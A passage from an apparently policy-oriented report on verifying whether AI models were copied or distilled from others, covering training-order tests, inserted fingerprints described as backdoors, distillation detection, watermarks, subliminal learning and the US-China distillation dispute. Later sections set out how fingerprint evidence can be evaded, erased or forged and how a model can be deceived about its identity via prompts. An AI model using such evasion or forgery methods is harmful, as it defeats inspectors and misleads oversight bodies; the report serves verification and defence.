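Most keys can be used only once, because the operator of a service can record and block a key after an inspector sends it. Nasery and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume that a tested key is public. At 100 keys per inspection, 24,576 keys would last for 245 inspections. *iSeal* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by tying the fingerprint to a secret kept outside the model, so that leaked prompts alone don't defeat it.

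A training order does not lose its value in this way. The guarantee against false matches holds even if everyone knows the order, so the developer can publish it and let others repeat the test. However, an operator who knows the order could try to remove the signal through further training.

The training-order test also works on existing models, if the developer shuffled the data and kept the records. Inserted fingerprints cannot trace descendants of today's open-weight models, because a developer cannot insert a fingerprint into weights that people have already downloaded. They could help with future releases and with secret models that nobody has yet stolen. A developer could also give each authorised copy its own keys, as arms control treaties have given missiles individual identifiers, to find out which copy leaked.

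A state accused of copying would have good reason to distrust its accuser's training records. Suppose Alder's developer wants to falsely claim that Heron was derived from Alder. It could run a million passages through Heron, sort them by the probabilities Heron assigns, and present the result as Alder's training order. This fake order would correlate strongly with Heron's probabilities even if the two models were unrelated. The developer could get a similar effect by choosing which passages to disclose after seeing Heron's probabilities.

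The simplest protection is for the developer to deposit a hash of its training order with a third party before Heron exists. A hash is a short code, computed from a file of any size, that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. The developer can keep the order itself secret until there is a dispute. It may be too late to do this convincingly for suspect models that are already in use.

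Choi and colleagues propose a stronger version for future models, in which the developer no longer chooses the order. Instead, a public program calculates it from a hash of the whole dataset and a number that the developer picks. A dishonest developer could still try many numbers or datasets to find an order that fits Heron. But each attempt would have only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of reaching a p-value of 10⁻²⁰, and nearly all the larger Pythia derivatives had p-values below that. An agreement that adopted this scheme and set a very strict threshold could therefore rule out this kind of forgery in practice.

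Fingerprint keys need the same protection. Otherwise, a claimant could question a rival's model, record its answers and claim that they were the secret responses all along. To prevent this, Russinovich and colleagues use a hash of all the questions to assign each one a response from a list of 256 phrases. Guessing all ten responses would be practically impossible, but they require only two. A dishonest claimant could start with ten questions that the rival's model already answers with phrases from the list. The hash would assign at least two of the right answers about once in 1,500 attempts, and reordering the list would allow a new attempt. A computer could do this in well under a second. The questions and the list therefore also need to be deposited before the suspect model appears, or the threshold has to be much higher.

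Secrecy is a separate problem. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, predicts that developers will refuse to reveal their data and weights to a verifier. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite copyright and competition as two reasons, and suggest that a developer disclose only the order in which the model trained on some harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test is still valid if the developer picks that part without looking at the probabilities the suspect model assigns to the text.

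Fingerprint keys cannot be partly public in the same way, so someone has to keep them secret. For their own refusal-vector method, Xu and Sheng suggest that developers deposit private fingerprints with a trusted third party. In a dispute, the third party would make the comparison and issue a binding verdict. They also consider a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data, but expect it to be complicated to build.

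States may also object to inserted fingerprints because they are technically backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave in ways its user does not expect. Russinovich and colleagues describe theirs as benign, but a government that runs a rival's open-weight model cannot easily confirm that thousands of secret triggers only produce odd words. The training-order test adds nothing to the model, and an accused state can rerun it on its own system using whatever part of the training order the accuser has published.

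## Does training on another model's answers leave evidence?

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Comparing their weights normally doesn't reveal it, because no weights pass between the models. An inspector can look for records showing that the student's developer collected the teacher's answers, or for the teacher's habits in the student's writing. US officials have based their public accusations against Chinese companies on the companies' access to American models, while researchers have mostly studied the students' writing.

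### The US accusations

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that the companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

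The agencies describe how the Chinese companies reached the American models through resellers, premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers, and "transfer stations", which are proxy services that get around geographic restrictions. They advise US companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. The evidence they describe comes from account and traffic patterns, not from tests on the models that the Chinese companies trained.

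The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the dates conflict. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3, but the original R1 cannot have been trained on Sonnet 4.5's answers.

Anthropic published more detailed figures the same month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes these exchanges with Claude to five companies:

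| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax of running its own proxy service through a shell company. Anthropic's earlier disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, describes tracing accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers through request metadata.

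Logs like these can show who collected answers, when, and on what subjects. They are weaker evidence of how those answers were used. Anthropic believes that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it also says that Alibaba used Claude to develop internal software and that Zhipu used it to grade other models' answers. Outsiders cannot check the logs, and Anthropic, which holds them, competes with the companies it accuses.

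### Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026. About a week later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He had already warned federal agencies in an April memo about distillers, most of them based in China (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). The September advisory also alleges that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

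Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports a reply from Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in a world-record 15 days. This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. But Fable 5 was in service before Anthropic switched it off on 12 June because of the US export order, so Moonshot could have collected answers earlier than Xia's dates imply. It could also have fine-tuned a nearly finished K3 on them, which takes far less time than pretraining.

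Anthropic's September report does little to settle the matter. It doesn't mention K3, and it describes Moonshot forwarding requests mostly to Opus, a different Claude model. The report's only case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model is an attempt by Zhipu. This does not refute the agencies, which may have other sources.

In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers interviewed after Kratsios's accusation pointed to the lack of evidence. No published test appears to have connected K3 with Fable 5 since then.

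### China's replies and the Reuters documents

China's government first responded directly on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal backing. The spokesperson also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training, but named none.

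The ministry replied to the advisory on 9 September, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

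These replies mix two defences, that the accusers have not proved their case and that distillation is normal. The second would be a good answer even if Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's output.

Developers' own publications are better evidence than either government's statements. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's researchers described training smaller Qwen models on material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025.

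An inspector could rely on admissions like these without testing anything. But they cover only what developers chose to publish, and a company that expects sanctions has good reason to stop publishing such admissions.

### Recognising a teacher by its habits

A student tends to copy its teacher's turns of phrase as well as its reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, for example, often writes "Let me start" or "let me try" when working on a mathematics problem, while Llama 3.3 prefers numbered headings such as "Step 1". Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, use such habits to identify the teacher from replies alone. Their method, SCOUT, works as follows:

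1. Send the same prompts to the suspect model and to each candidate teacher.
2. Replace every word with its part of speech, so that "Let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. Count all runs of three to five tags.
3. Average the counts for each candidate to make a profile, and drop the 15 percent of patterns that vary least between candidates.
4. Measure the distance from each of the suspect's replies to each profile.
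5. For each candidate, subtract the average distance from the other candidates' replies to that profile, then divide by the spread of those distances.
6. Name the candidate with the lowest score, or nobody if the runner-up is too close.

The fifth step corrects for candidates whose style is close to everyone's. Suppose Heron's developer trained it from scratch on Alder's answers, and the inspector also considers a third model, Birch. Heron's average distance is 0.30 from Alder and 0.28 from Birch, so Birch is slightly closer. The other candidates average 0.45 from Alder with a spread of 0.05, and 0.32 from Birch with a spread of 0.04. Heron's score is therefore (0.30 − 0.45)/0.05 = −3 for Alder and (0.28 − 0.32)/0.04 = −1 for Birch. Alder has the lower score, so the method selects it as the teacher.

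Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and on 12 public models that other developers had made by training those two further. Ten of the 12 were not trained on any more of R1's answers after the original distillation. SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates for all 12, on both mathematics and conversation prompts. It did not pick R1 for the two base models from before the distillation.

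That experiment required the method to select a teacher every time. In a separate experiment that allowed it to return no match, Jang and colleagues tested 19 small student models for each type of prompt. The method identified the right teacher for 18 of them in mathematics and 15 in conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the method never matched a student to another model. With only 19 students in each set, however, the false-match rate could still be as high as about 15 percent.

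The method can identify a teacher only if that teacher is among the candidates tested, and close relatives of the teacher make exact identification much harder. Jang and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning could hide the original teacher completely, so a negative result does not show that a developer never used a model's answers.

### Comparing a student with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for a change between two versions of the suspect model. If the later version learned from Alder's answers, it should have become better at predicting them. For each candidate teacher, the tester calculates

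score = average log-probability per token under the later version − the same average under the earlier version.

If Heron's average log-probability rises from −1.10 to −0.95 for Alder's answers and from −1.20 to −1.15 for Birch's, Alder scores 0.15 and Birch scores 0.05. The tester names Alder as the more likely source, but reports distillation only if the 0.10 margin is significantly above a threshold set on other models.

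Rawat and colleagues trained their 19 students on about 1,000 answers each. That was enough to raise one small Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test from 39.8 to 53.4 percent, which gives some support to the idea that Moonshot could have distilled Fable late in K3's development. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students, but only 13 passed the stricter detection test. Those 13 included only one of the seven students trained on answers from Llama 3.3, which does not write out its reasoning before answering.

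The table compares the two methods. The last two rows come from experiments by Jang and colleagues, who ran both methods on the 12 descendants of the R1 students.

| | SCOUT | Rawat and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector needs from the suspect | Replies | Token probabilities, from both the suspect and an earlier version |
| Mathematics students detected | 18 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
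| False detections with the true teacher removed | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 if the threshold was set without that teacher's students |
| R1 descendants identified, mathematics prompts | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12, or 3 of 12 if the earlier version was already distilled |
| R1 descendants identified, conversation prompts | 12 of 12 | 0 to 4 of 12 |

Access to the teacher's reasoning matters even more than access to the earlier version. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, their success rate for R1's students fell from 100 percent to zero. Anthropic and OpenAI both withhold their models' full reasoning, so an outside inspector would need their help to test for distillation from Claude or GPT in this way.

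Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose teachers are unconfirmed. R1 ranked as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top for R1 itself. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the top candidates were R1 and an earlier QwQ model. The researchers describe all three cases as preliminary and call the GPT-OSS conclusion highly uncertain. The only earlier OpenAI model with public weights that they could use for the main comparison was the much older GPT-2 XL. If correct, the GPT-OSS result would support China's complaint about American companies. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which partly funded the work and has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

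Testing K3 would be difficult with either method. The agencies allege that Moonshot used Claude Opus 4.1 and several versions of Sonnet as well as Fable 5, so a general resemblance to Claude would not confirm the specific charge. They also say Moonshot's campaign began by mid-2025, so earlier Kimi models may already have learned from Claude and would make poor references.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test meant to work without the cooperation of the teacher's developer. It requires the student's weights but neither the teacher's weights nor the training data. Rawat and colleagues class the paper with work on image models, so it is not yet evidence about chatbots.

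### Watermarks

A developer can watermark its model's answers to help detect distillation. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two random halves before each token, then slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the bias, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured tokens. A student model trained on enough of this text may learn a weaker version of the same bias.

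Suppose a suspect model chooses favoured tokens 52 percent of the time in a sample of 10,000. An unrelated model should choose them half the time, because the key is random. Then

z = (0.52 − 0.50) / √(0.25/10,000) = 4,

and the p-value is about 0.00003. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, so the inspector should count repeated phrases only once. As with a shuffled training order, the result does not depend on finding good control models.

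Rawat and colleagues note, however, that later training can often weaken or remove the watermark. The watermark also has to be in place before anyone collects the answers, so it could help with K3 only if Anthropic was already using one when Moonshot allegedly queried Fable 5. Even finding a clear watermark would not prove deliberate distillation, because a developer could accidentally collect watermarked text from the web.

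### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when those outputs have no visible connection to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student sometimes answers that it loves cats.

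Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed mainly between models that shared a base. If this finding is reliable, the effect would be more useful for detecting shared weights than distillation. An inspector could give Alder a harmless trait, train a copy of Heron on numbers Alder generated, and check whether the trait appeared in the copy.

The effect is too fragile for inspectors to rely on, and an inspector who saw no transfer would learn almost nothing about the models' origins. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number sequences per experiment and fine-tuned a Qwen model with adapters of different sizes. In one set-up, the student named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers, up from 8.9 percent before training. That fell to 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any adapter size. The effect disappeared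 when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

### When a model gives another company's name

Users have reported Kimi calling itself Claude, and Claude calling itself DeepSeek when prompted in Chinese. A model has no special knowledge of its own origin and produces a name that is likely in the context, though screenshots of these answers spread quickly because they look like confessions. The public web now contains many chatbot transcripts in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude, so a developer who trains on ordinary web text will collect many of them without querying any rival's model.

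A service can also give the wrong name because it forwards requests to another model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. A customer who asked for the model's name might have received a truthful reply from Claude. Forwarding would also mislead a test such as SCOUT, so an inspector should run the suspect's weights herself where she can. System prompts can also lead a model to give the wrong name. The US agencies say that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

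A model calling itself Claude is only weak evidence that it was distilled from Claude. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 percent of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and so do 20 percent of models trained only on web text. An inspector who sees a model do this should raise her estimate of distillation from 50 to only 60 percent. A correct name is also weak evidence against distillation, since a developer can replace "Claude" with its own product's name throughout the training data.

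### Whether distillation should count as derivation in law

The US and Chinese governments have discussed distillation mainly as possible theft. In July 2026, according to AsiaOne, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that collecting American models' output might in some cases amount to stealing intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against it where it involved theft, but made no concrete commitments.

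Distillation itself is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems. Those terms bind only those who agree to them, and a company that buys transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have done so. Even a proven breach of contract would not make the student a derived model. A rule on derivation would go further and extend the legal duties attached to the teacher model to the student, as Google's Gemma terms already do by contract.

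The main argument for such a rule is that governments control models because of the models' abilities. If a student acquires the abilities that justified controlling its teacher, whether weights were copied hardly matters to a government. Anthropic adds that a student can gain dangerous abilities without the teacher's safeguards, even when the collected answers contain little about dangerous subjects.

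But a student may acquire only some of its teacher's skills, and a rule that counts every student as a descendant of its teacher would cover a great many models. Jang and colleagues note that developers used answers from GPT-4o to fine-tune the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. If R1 learned from o1, every student of R1 might also count as a descendant of o1. The rule would also apply to any American model trained on Chinese models' answers, which is the point of China's complaint about double standards.

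A threshold would avoid some of these problems. The rescinded US Diffusion Rule set one at ten percent of the student's training operations, but the available tests do not measure the teacher's share of the training. In an experiment by Rawat and colleagues, the method identified the right teacher after a student had trained on only 32 of its answers, so a match could result from a few dozen examples or several million. To apply a threshold, an inspector would need the student's training records, held by the accused company, or the teacher's access logs, held by its rival.

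## Can the evidence be erased or forged?

Ordinary changes such as fine-tuning leave most of the evidence in a model's weights intact but weaken the evidence in its answers. Deliberate evasion is harder to counter, because a state that expects an inspection can choose its changes to defeat the test. Dishonest parties can also forge a match, either to make a model look derived from an unrelated one or to accuse an innocent developer of copying.

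### Which tests survive ordinary changes?

LeafBench, the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, covers 13 kinds of modification. The researchers started with seven base models of 1.1 to 14 billion parameters and collected at least seven public derivatives of each. They also ran models with different system prompts, sampling settings and search components. They compared each of the 149 resulting instances with 13 possible source models, for a total of 1,937 pairs.

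The table shows how well each group of tests distinguished derived models from unrelated ones, measured by AUC. A perfect test scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The weight comparisons are HuRef and the profile of attention weights.

| Change to the model | Two weight comparisons | Activations (REEF) | Four tests on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Fine-tuning with a small adapter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51–0.66 |
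| Quantization | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.53–0.74 |
| Merging | 0.99–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Distillation | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.52–0.57 |
| System prompts | Not affected | Not affected | 0.59–0.76 |
| Sampling settings | Not affected | Not affected | 0.62–0.76 |
| Retrieved documents | Not affected | Not affected | 0.57–0.70 |

Changes at deployment don't alter the weights, so they don't affect a test that reads or runs the weights directly. The tests that used the model's replies did poorly throughout, and they generally did worse after changes to the weights than after changes at deployment. At a false-match rate of 1 percent, they detected only 23 to 36 percent of derived models.

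Distillation alone passes on no weights, so the perfect scores for distillation suggest that the distilled models in LeafBench started as copies of the listed base, as DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models did.

The replies identified the source model more reliably when it was a chat model. One test, TRAP, had an AUC of 0.78 to 0.89 for chat models but 0.50 to 0.71 for models straight from pretraining. Shao and colleagues think this is because chat models answer more predictably. Even if a rule names the pretrained model, an inspector should also compare the suspect model with any chat versions its developer could have started from.

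LeafBench does not cover memorized sequences, but in other experiments Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect a base model's training order after trillions of tokens of further training. Inserted fingerprints also survive routine changes fairly well. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, nearly all the bits that encode the owner's identity remained readable after fine-tuning on three public datasets, as did 97 to 100 percent after quantization to 4 bits per weight. Pruning did more damage, especially when the researchers removed weights at random, but in most cases the owner's identity was still recoverable with up to 40 percent of the weights pruned.

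### Deliberate evasion

The survey by Liu and colleagues distinguishes ordinary modifications from changes meant to remove or forge evidence. LeafBench mostly covers ordinary modifications. It includes two simple kinds of interference, but neither is comparable to what a state could do if it knew the test and had months to prepare.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that an operator with a model's weights could defeat ten recent interface tests, most of them completely, while keeping the model useful.

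A negative result is much less informative if the developer would have altered a derived model to avoid detection. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Heron derives from Alder. Her test detects 85 percent of ordinary derived models and has a false-match rate of 1 percent. If she finds no match, the probability that Heron is derived falls to 13 percent. But if Heron's developer would have altered a derived model, and the test detects only 10 percent of such models, the probability falls only to 48 percent. A match would still be strong evidence, raising the probability to 99 percent in the first case and 91 percent in the second.

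An inspector with access to the weights is in a better position. Developers can easily rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers, but tests can be designed so that this doesn't affect them. Ritch describes each layer by its effect on the tokens in the vocabulary, which stay the same however a developer rearranges the weights. Ritch's distance measure never rose above 0.000005 in 17 edits that left the models' answers unchanged, while ten steps of fine-tuning raised it to 0.0046. The edits included rotations of the values that pass between layers, which would destroy Thakur and Khoury's score. However, Ritch did not test the measure against an adversary and acknowledges that one might be able to hide a model's lineage.

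### What erasure costs

Ritch's results also indicate roughly how drastic a change must be before the evidence in the weights disappears. The table lists medians for the weight distance and for PhyloLM, an older measure based on models' short completions of the same prompts. The two scales are not comparable.

| Relationship | Pairs | Distance between weights | Distance between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
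| Fine-tuned model and its base | 59 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Merged model and a parent | 32 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Base narrowed by pruning | 3 | 1.06 | 2.84 |
| Continued pretraining | 9 | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Pruning, then long distillation | 2 | 1.565 | 0.44 |
| Unrelated models, same developer | 3,807 | 1.568 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated models, different developers | 2,625 | 1.568 | 1.16 |

Continued pretraining moves a model's weights away from those of its base model, covering most of the distance that separates unrelated models. The derivation usually remains detectable because distances between unrelated models cluster very tightly around 1.568. Pruning followed by long distillation brings the distance to 1.565, which is too close to that value to determine whether the models are related.

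Comparisons of weights and of answers also fail on different modifications. Pruned and distilled models still gave answers close to those of their bases, but pruning that narrowed a model changed its answers more than its weights. Someone trying to hide a model's origin would therefore have to defeat both tests. Similar answers are weaker evidence on their own, though, because unrelated models from the same developer also tend to answer alike.

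Removing the evidence by ordinary retraining seems to require a lot of compute. The test by Zhu and colleagues still connected Llemma to Llama 2 after further training on 37.5 percent as many tokens as the original run. For a base model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, the same proportion would be 3.75×10²⁵ operations, which is 375 times the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft agreement. A state trying to hide a forbidden base model this way would therefore also have to hide a very large training run.

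The published experiments do not show how much more retraining would be enough to erase the evidence. If it took as much computation as the original training run, a violator with enough chips might have little reason to copy a model instead of training a new one, although copying might still avoid failed experiments and data collection. A violator without enough chips has more reason to copy but is less able to do the retraining.

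These costs apply only to someone who retrains a model without targeting a particular test. A targeted change can cost far less, as the reordering of hidden units shows, so the cost of evasion depends on the weakest test the inspector relies on. Pruning and distillation also make a model less capable. Llama 3.2-1B, which Ritch's measure did not detect, is an eighth of the size of the model it came from.

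### Making an unrelated model look derived

A company that wants an exemption for models built on open weights may try to fake a connection to an open-weight model. The simplest way is to name a false parent. Ritch checked 101 parent models listed on Hugging Face and found two with no detectable connection to the model that listed them. Both may be innocent. Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, for example, lists a parent twice its size, so heavy pruning could explain the result. But anyone can type in a parent's name, so an official should not grant an exemption based on the listed name alone.

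Imitation can also fool tests that identify a model from its replies. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) reports that a weaker model could pass for a stronger one in up to 95 percent of trials, slightly more often than the stronger model was correctly identified.

A resemblance throughout the weights is much harder to fake, because a model with that resemblance almost certainly contains the other model's weights. The remaining risk is that a company includes a few layers from an open-weight model and describes the whole system as a descendant of that model. An inspector can guard against this by asking for layer-by-layer results, and the rule needs to define how much of a system must be inherited for it to count as a descendant.

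### False accusations

An accuser can make an unrelated model appear to match by choosing the test prompts after seeing the model's answers. Suppose Heron is unrelated to Alder but agrees with it on a quarter of 10,000 prompts. Alder's developer picks 20 of the 2,500 prompts on which the two models agree and presents only those. Heron matches on all 20, and the usual calculation gives a p-value of 0.25²⁰, or about 1 in a trillion. That p-value is invalid because the developer selected the prompts for agreement.

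Choosing among tests has the same effect, but milder. An accuser who runs 50 independent tests, each with a 1 percent false-match rate, has a 39 percent chance of at least one match against an unrelated model.

Even a good weight comparison can support a false accusation. If Heron's weights are public, Alder's developer could alter a copy and claim that it is a secret model from which Heron was derived. The comparison would correctly show that the two models are related, but the altered copy would be the one derived from Heron.

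Some measures also give high scores to unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that CKA, the similarity score REEF uses, depends on the number of statements and activations per statement. With few statements and many activations, each statement's similarity to itself dominates the calculation for both models, which makes the models look alike.

By a rough calculation, this effect gives two unrelated sets of random numbers an expected score of about d/(d + n), where d is the number of activations and n the number of statements. With 4,096 activations and the 200 statements that REEF uses, the score is about 0.95. With 20,000 statements it falls to 0.17. Real activations are not random numbers, so the actual bias will differ, but an accuser could still present a high score as proof of copying. A corrected version of CKA removes the bias by leaving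 out each statement's similarity to itself.

### Registering the test in advance

The first remedy is to deposit the whole test in advance, along with the training orders and fingerprint keys. Before the suspect model exists, the developer deposits with a neutral body a dated hash of the base model's weights, the prompts, the scoring method and the threshold. This prevents selective choice of prompts and exposes a developer who later tries to pass off a copy of someone else's model as the original.

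But a date does not show that the test is fair. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, studied accusers who registered their evidence before the suspect model existed and knew nothing about it. In experiments on image classifiers, these accusers chose test images that independent models tend to handle in the same way. With a realistic threshold, their false claims succeeded against all six ownership tests studied. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service gave the supposedly incriminating answer for 68 percent of the images in five of the tests.

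*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for three other tests. On a set of dog photographs, the average distance between an accuser's model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093 when the accuser chose the images. Genuine copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the independent models appeared more similar to the accuser's model than the copies did.

*FIT-Print* attributes false claims to tests that only check whether two models respond alike. In its alternative, the developer registers a signature in advance, a string of plus and minus ones, and prepares inputs that make the base model produce it. A suspect model matches only if its responses reproduce the registered signature. *FIT-Print* reports that this method recognised every reused model and produced no false alarms on independent ones. The idea should carry over to language models, but its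 experiments on false claims do not show how well.

### Random keys and neutral controls

A neutral registrar can provide a stronger guarantee by choosing the signature at random. Suppose Alder's developer submits 64 questions before release, with two acceptable answers to each. The registrar tosses a coin for each question to pick Alder's secret answer, and the developer trains Alder to give it. An unrelated model should give, on average, at most half of the secret answers, whatever text it learned from. The chance that it gives 52 or more is about 1 in 4 million, while a derived model that still gives 90 percent of them will nearly always reach 52.

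The developer must write the questions before learning the assigned answers. Otherwise, it might choose questions that most models would answer that way. It also must not be able to keep asking for new coin tosses until it gets a convenient result.

Liu and colleagues recommend that the judge generate the test inputs. This is more work when the test relies on an inserted fingerprint, because the judge has to deal with every developer before release, even if no dispute ever arises. If the test leaves the model unchanged, the judge can wait for a dispute and then create the inputs from the base model.

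Another remedy is to run the accuser's test on control models that the judge knows to be independent. If the test identifies these as copies, the judge should reject the claim. The judge should keep the controls private and limit the number of claims, since an accuser might use repeated attempts to develop a test that identifies the suspect model as a copy but not the controls.

Training independent controls is practical for small image models but not for frontier language models, so an international body would probably have to use existing models from developers with no stake in the dispute. Few of these will resemble the suspect model closely enough to be useful. Even if a test matches none of 30 suitable controls, its false-match rate could be nearly 10 percent. Controls can therefore expose a test that matches almost everything, but random keys or a shuffled training order are better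 for showing that a false match is extremely unlikely.

Liu and colleagues also considered a cryptographic proof that the accuser had followed the rules when creating the test. To be secure, the proof would have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which they think would take far too much computation. Another option is to train models that don't derive from the accuser's to resist false matches. In one experiment, this reduced the share of false matches from 94 to 33 percent, but the protected model's accuracy fell from 86.3 to 83.1 percent. It would be odd to make the accused accept a less accurate model to guard against a dishonest accuser.

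### A signature in the output probabilities

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a natural feature of language models that is very hard to imitate without the weights. Just before a model calculates its token scores, it rescales its internal values so that their squares always add up to the same number, which places them on the surface of a sphere with many dimensions. The final layer then stretches, rotates and shifts this sphere, so the scores lie on the surface of an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's shape depends on the final layer's weights and is different for each model.

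In symbols, the scores are

ℓ = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β)

where x̂ is the internal list, rescaled to length 1. The lists γ and β stretch and shift its entries, ⊙ means that the software multiplies entry by entry, and the matrix W turns the result into one score per token. To check an output, a verifier reverses these steps and sees whether the recovered list has length 1.

Suppose a toy model produces only two scores, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and its final layer stretches a unit circle by a factor of 3 along the ℓ₁ axis. Every genuine output then satisfies (ℓ₁/3)² + ℓ₂² = 1. The output (1.8, 0.8) passes because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The output (2.4, 1.0) gives 1.64, so this model did not produce it.

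Finlayson and colleagues tested the check on outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. The true source always had the smallest distance by several orders of magnitude, and one generation step was enough to identify it. The verifier does not need the prompt or the rest of the model, so a developer could give the final layer to a trusted third party and keep everything else secret.

The check requires an interface that returns probabilities for at least as many tokens as there are entries in the internal list, which is 4,096 for Llama 3 8B and 8,192 for Llama 3 70B. Finlayson and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider offering token probabilities, and only for a few models.

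Checking takes little computation. The final layer of the larger Llama model has about a billion weights, 1.5 percent of the total. After some one-off preparation, a check takes about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in roughly a second.

Forgery is much harder. With known methods, someone without the weights has to reconstruct the ellipsoid from the model's outputs. For a model the size of the larger Llama, that would take about 34 million outputs and cost over $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo prices. The fitting time grows with the sixth power of the internal list's length, so doubling the length multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate from small models to estimate that the fitting would take thousands of years of computing for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, but they warn against taking the figure too literally and have not ruled out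 a shortcut. The protection applies only to models whose weights are secret, since anyone can read the final layer of an open-weight model.

The signature does not survive normal fine-tuning, which changes the final layer. The check could distinguish the finished Olmo 2 from a copy saved slightly earlier in training. According to the formula, an adapter that changes only earlier layers should leave the ellipsoid intact, so a match could sometimes reveal a derived model. But a developer can easily change the final layer, so a failed check is no evidence that a model wasn't derived from a given base. The signature is better suited to confirming that a service runs exactly the weights an inspector has seen.

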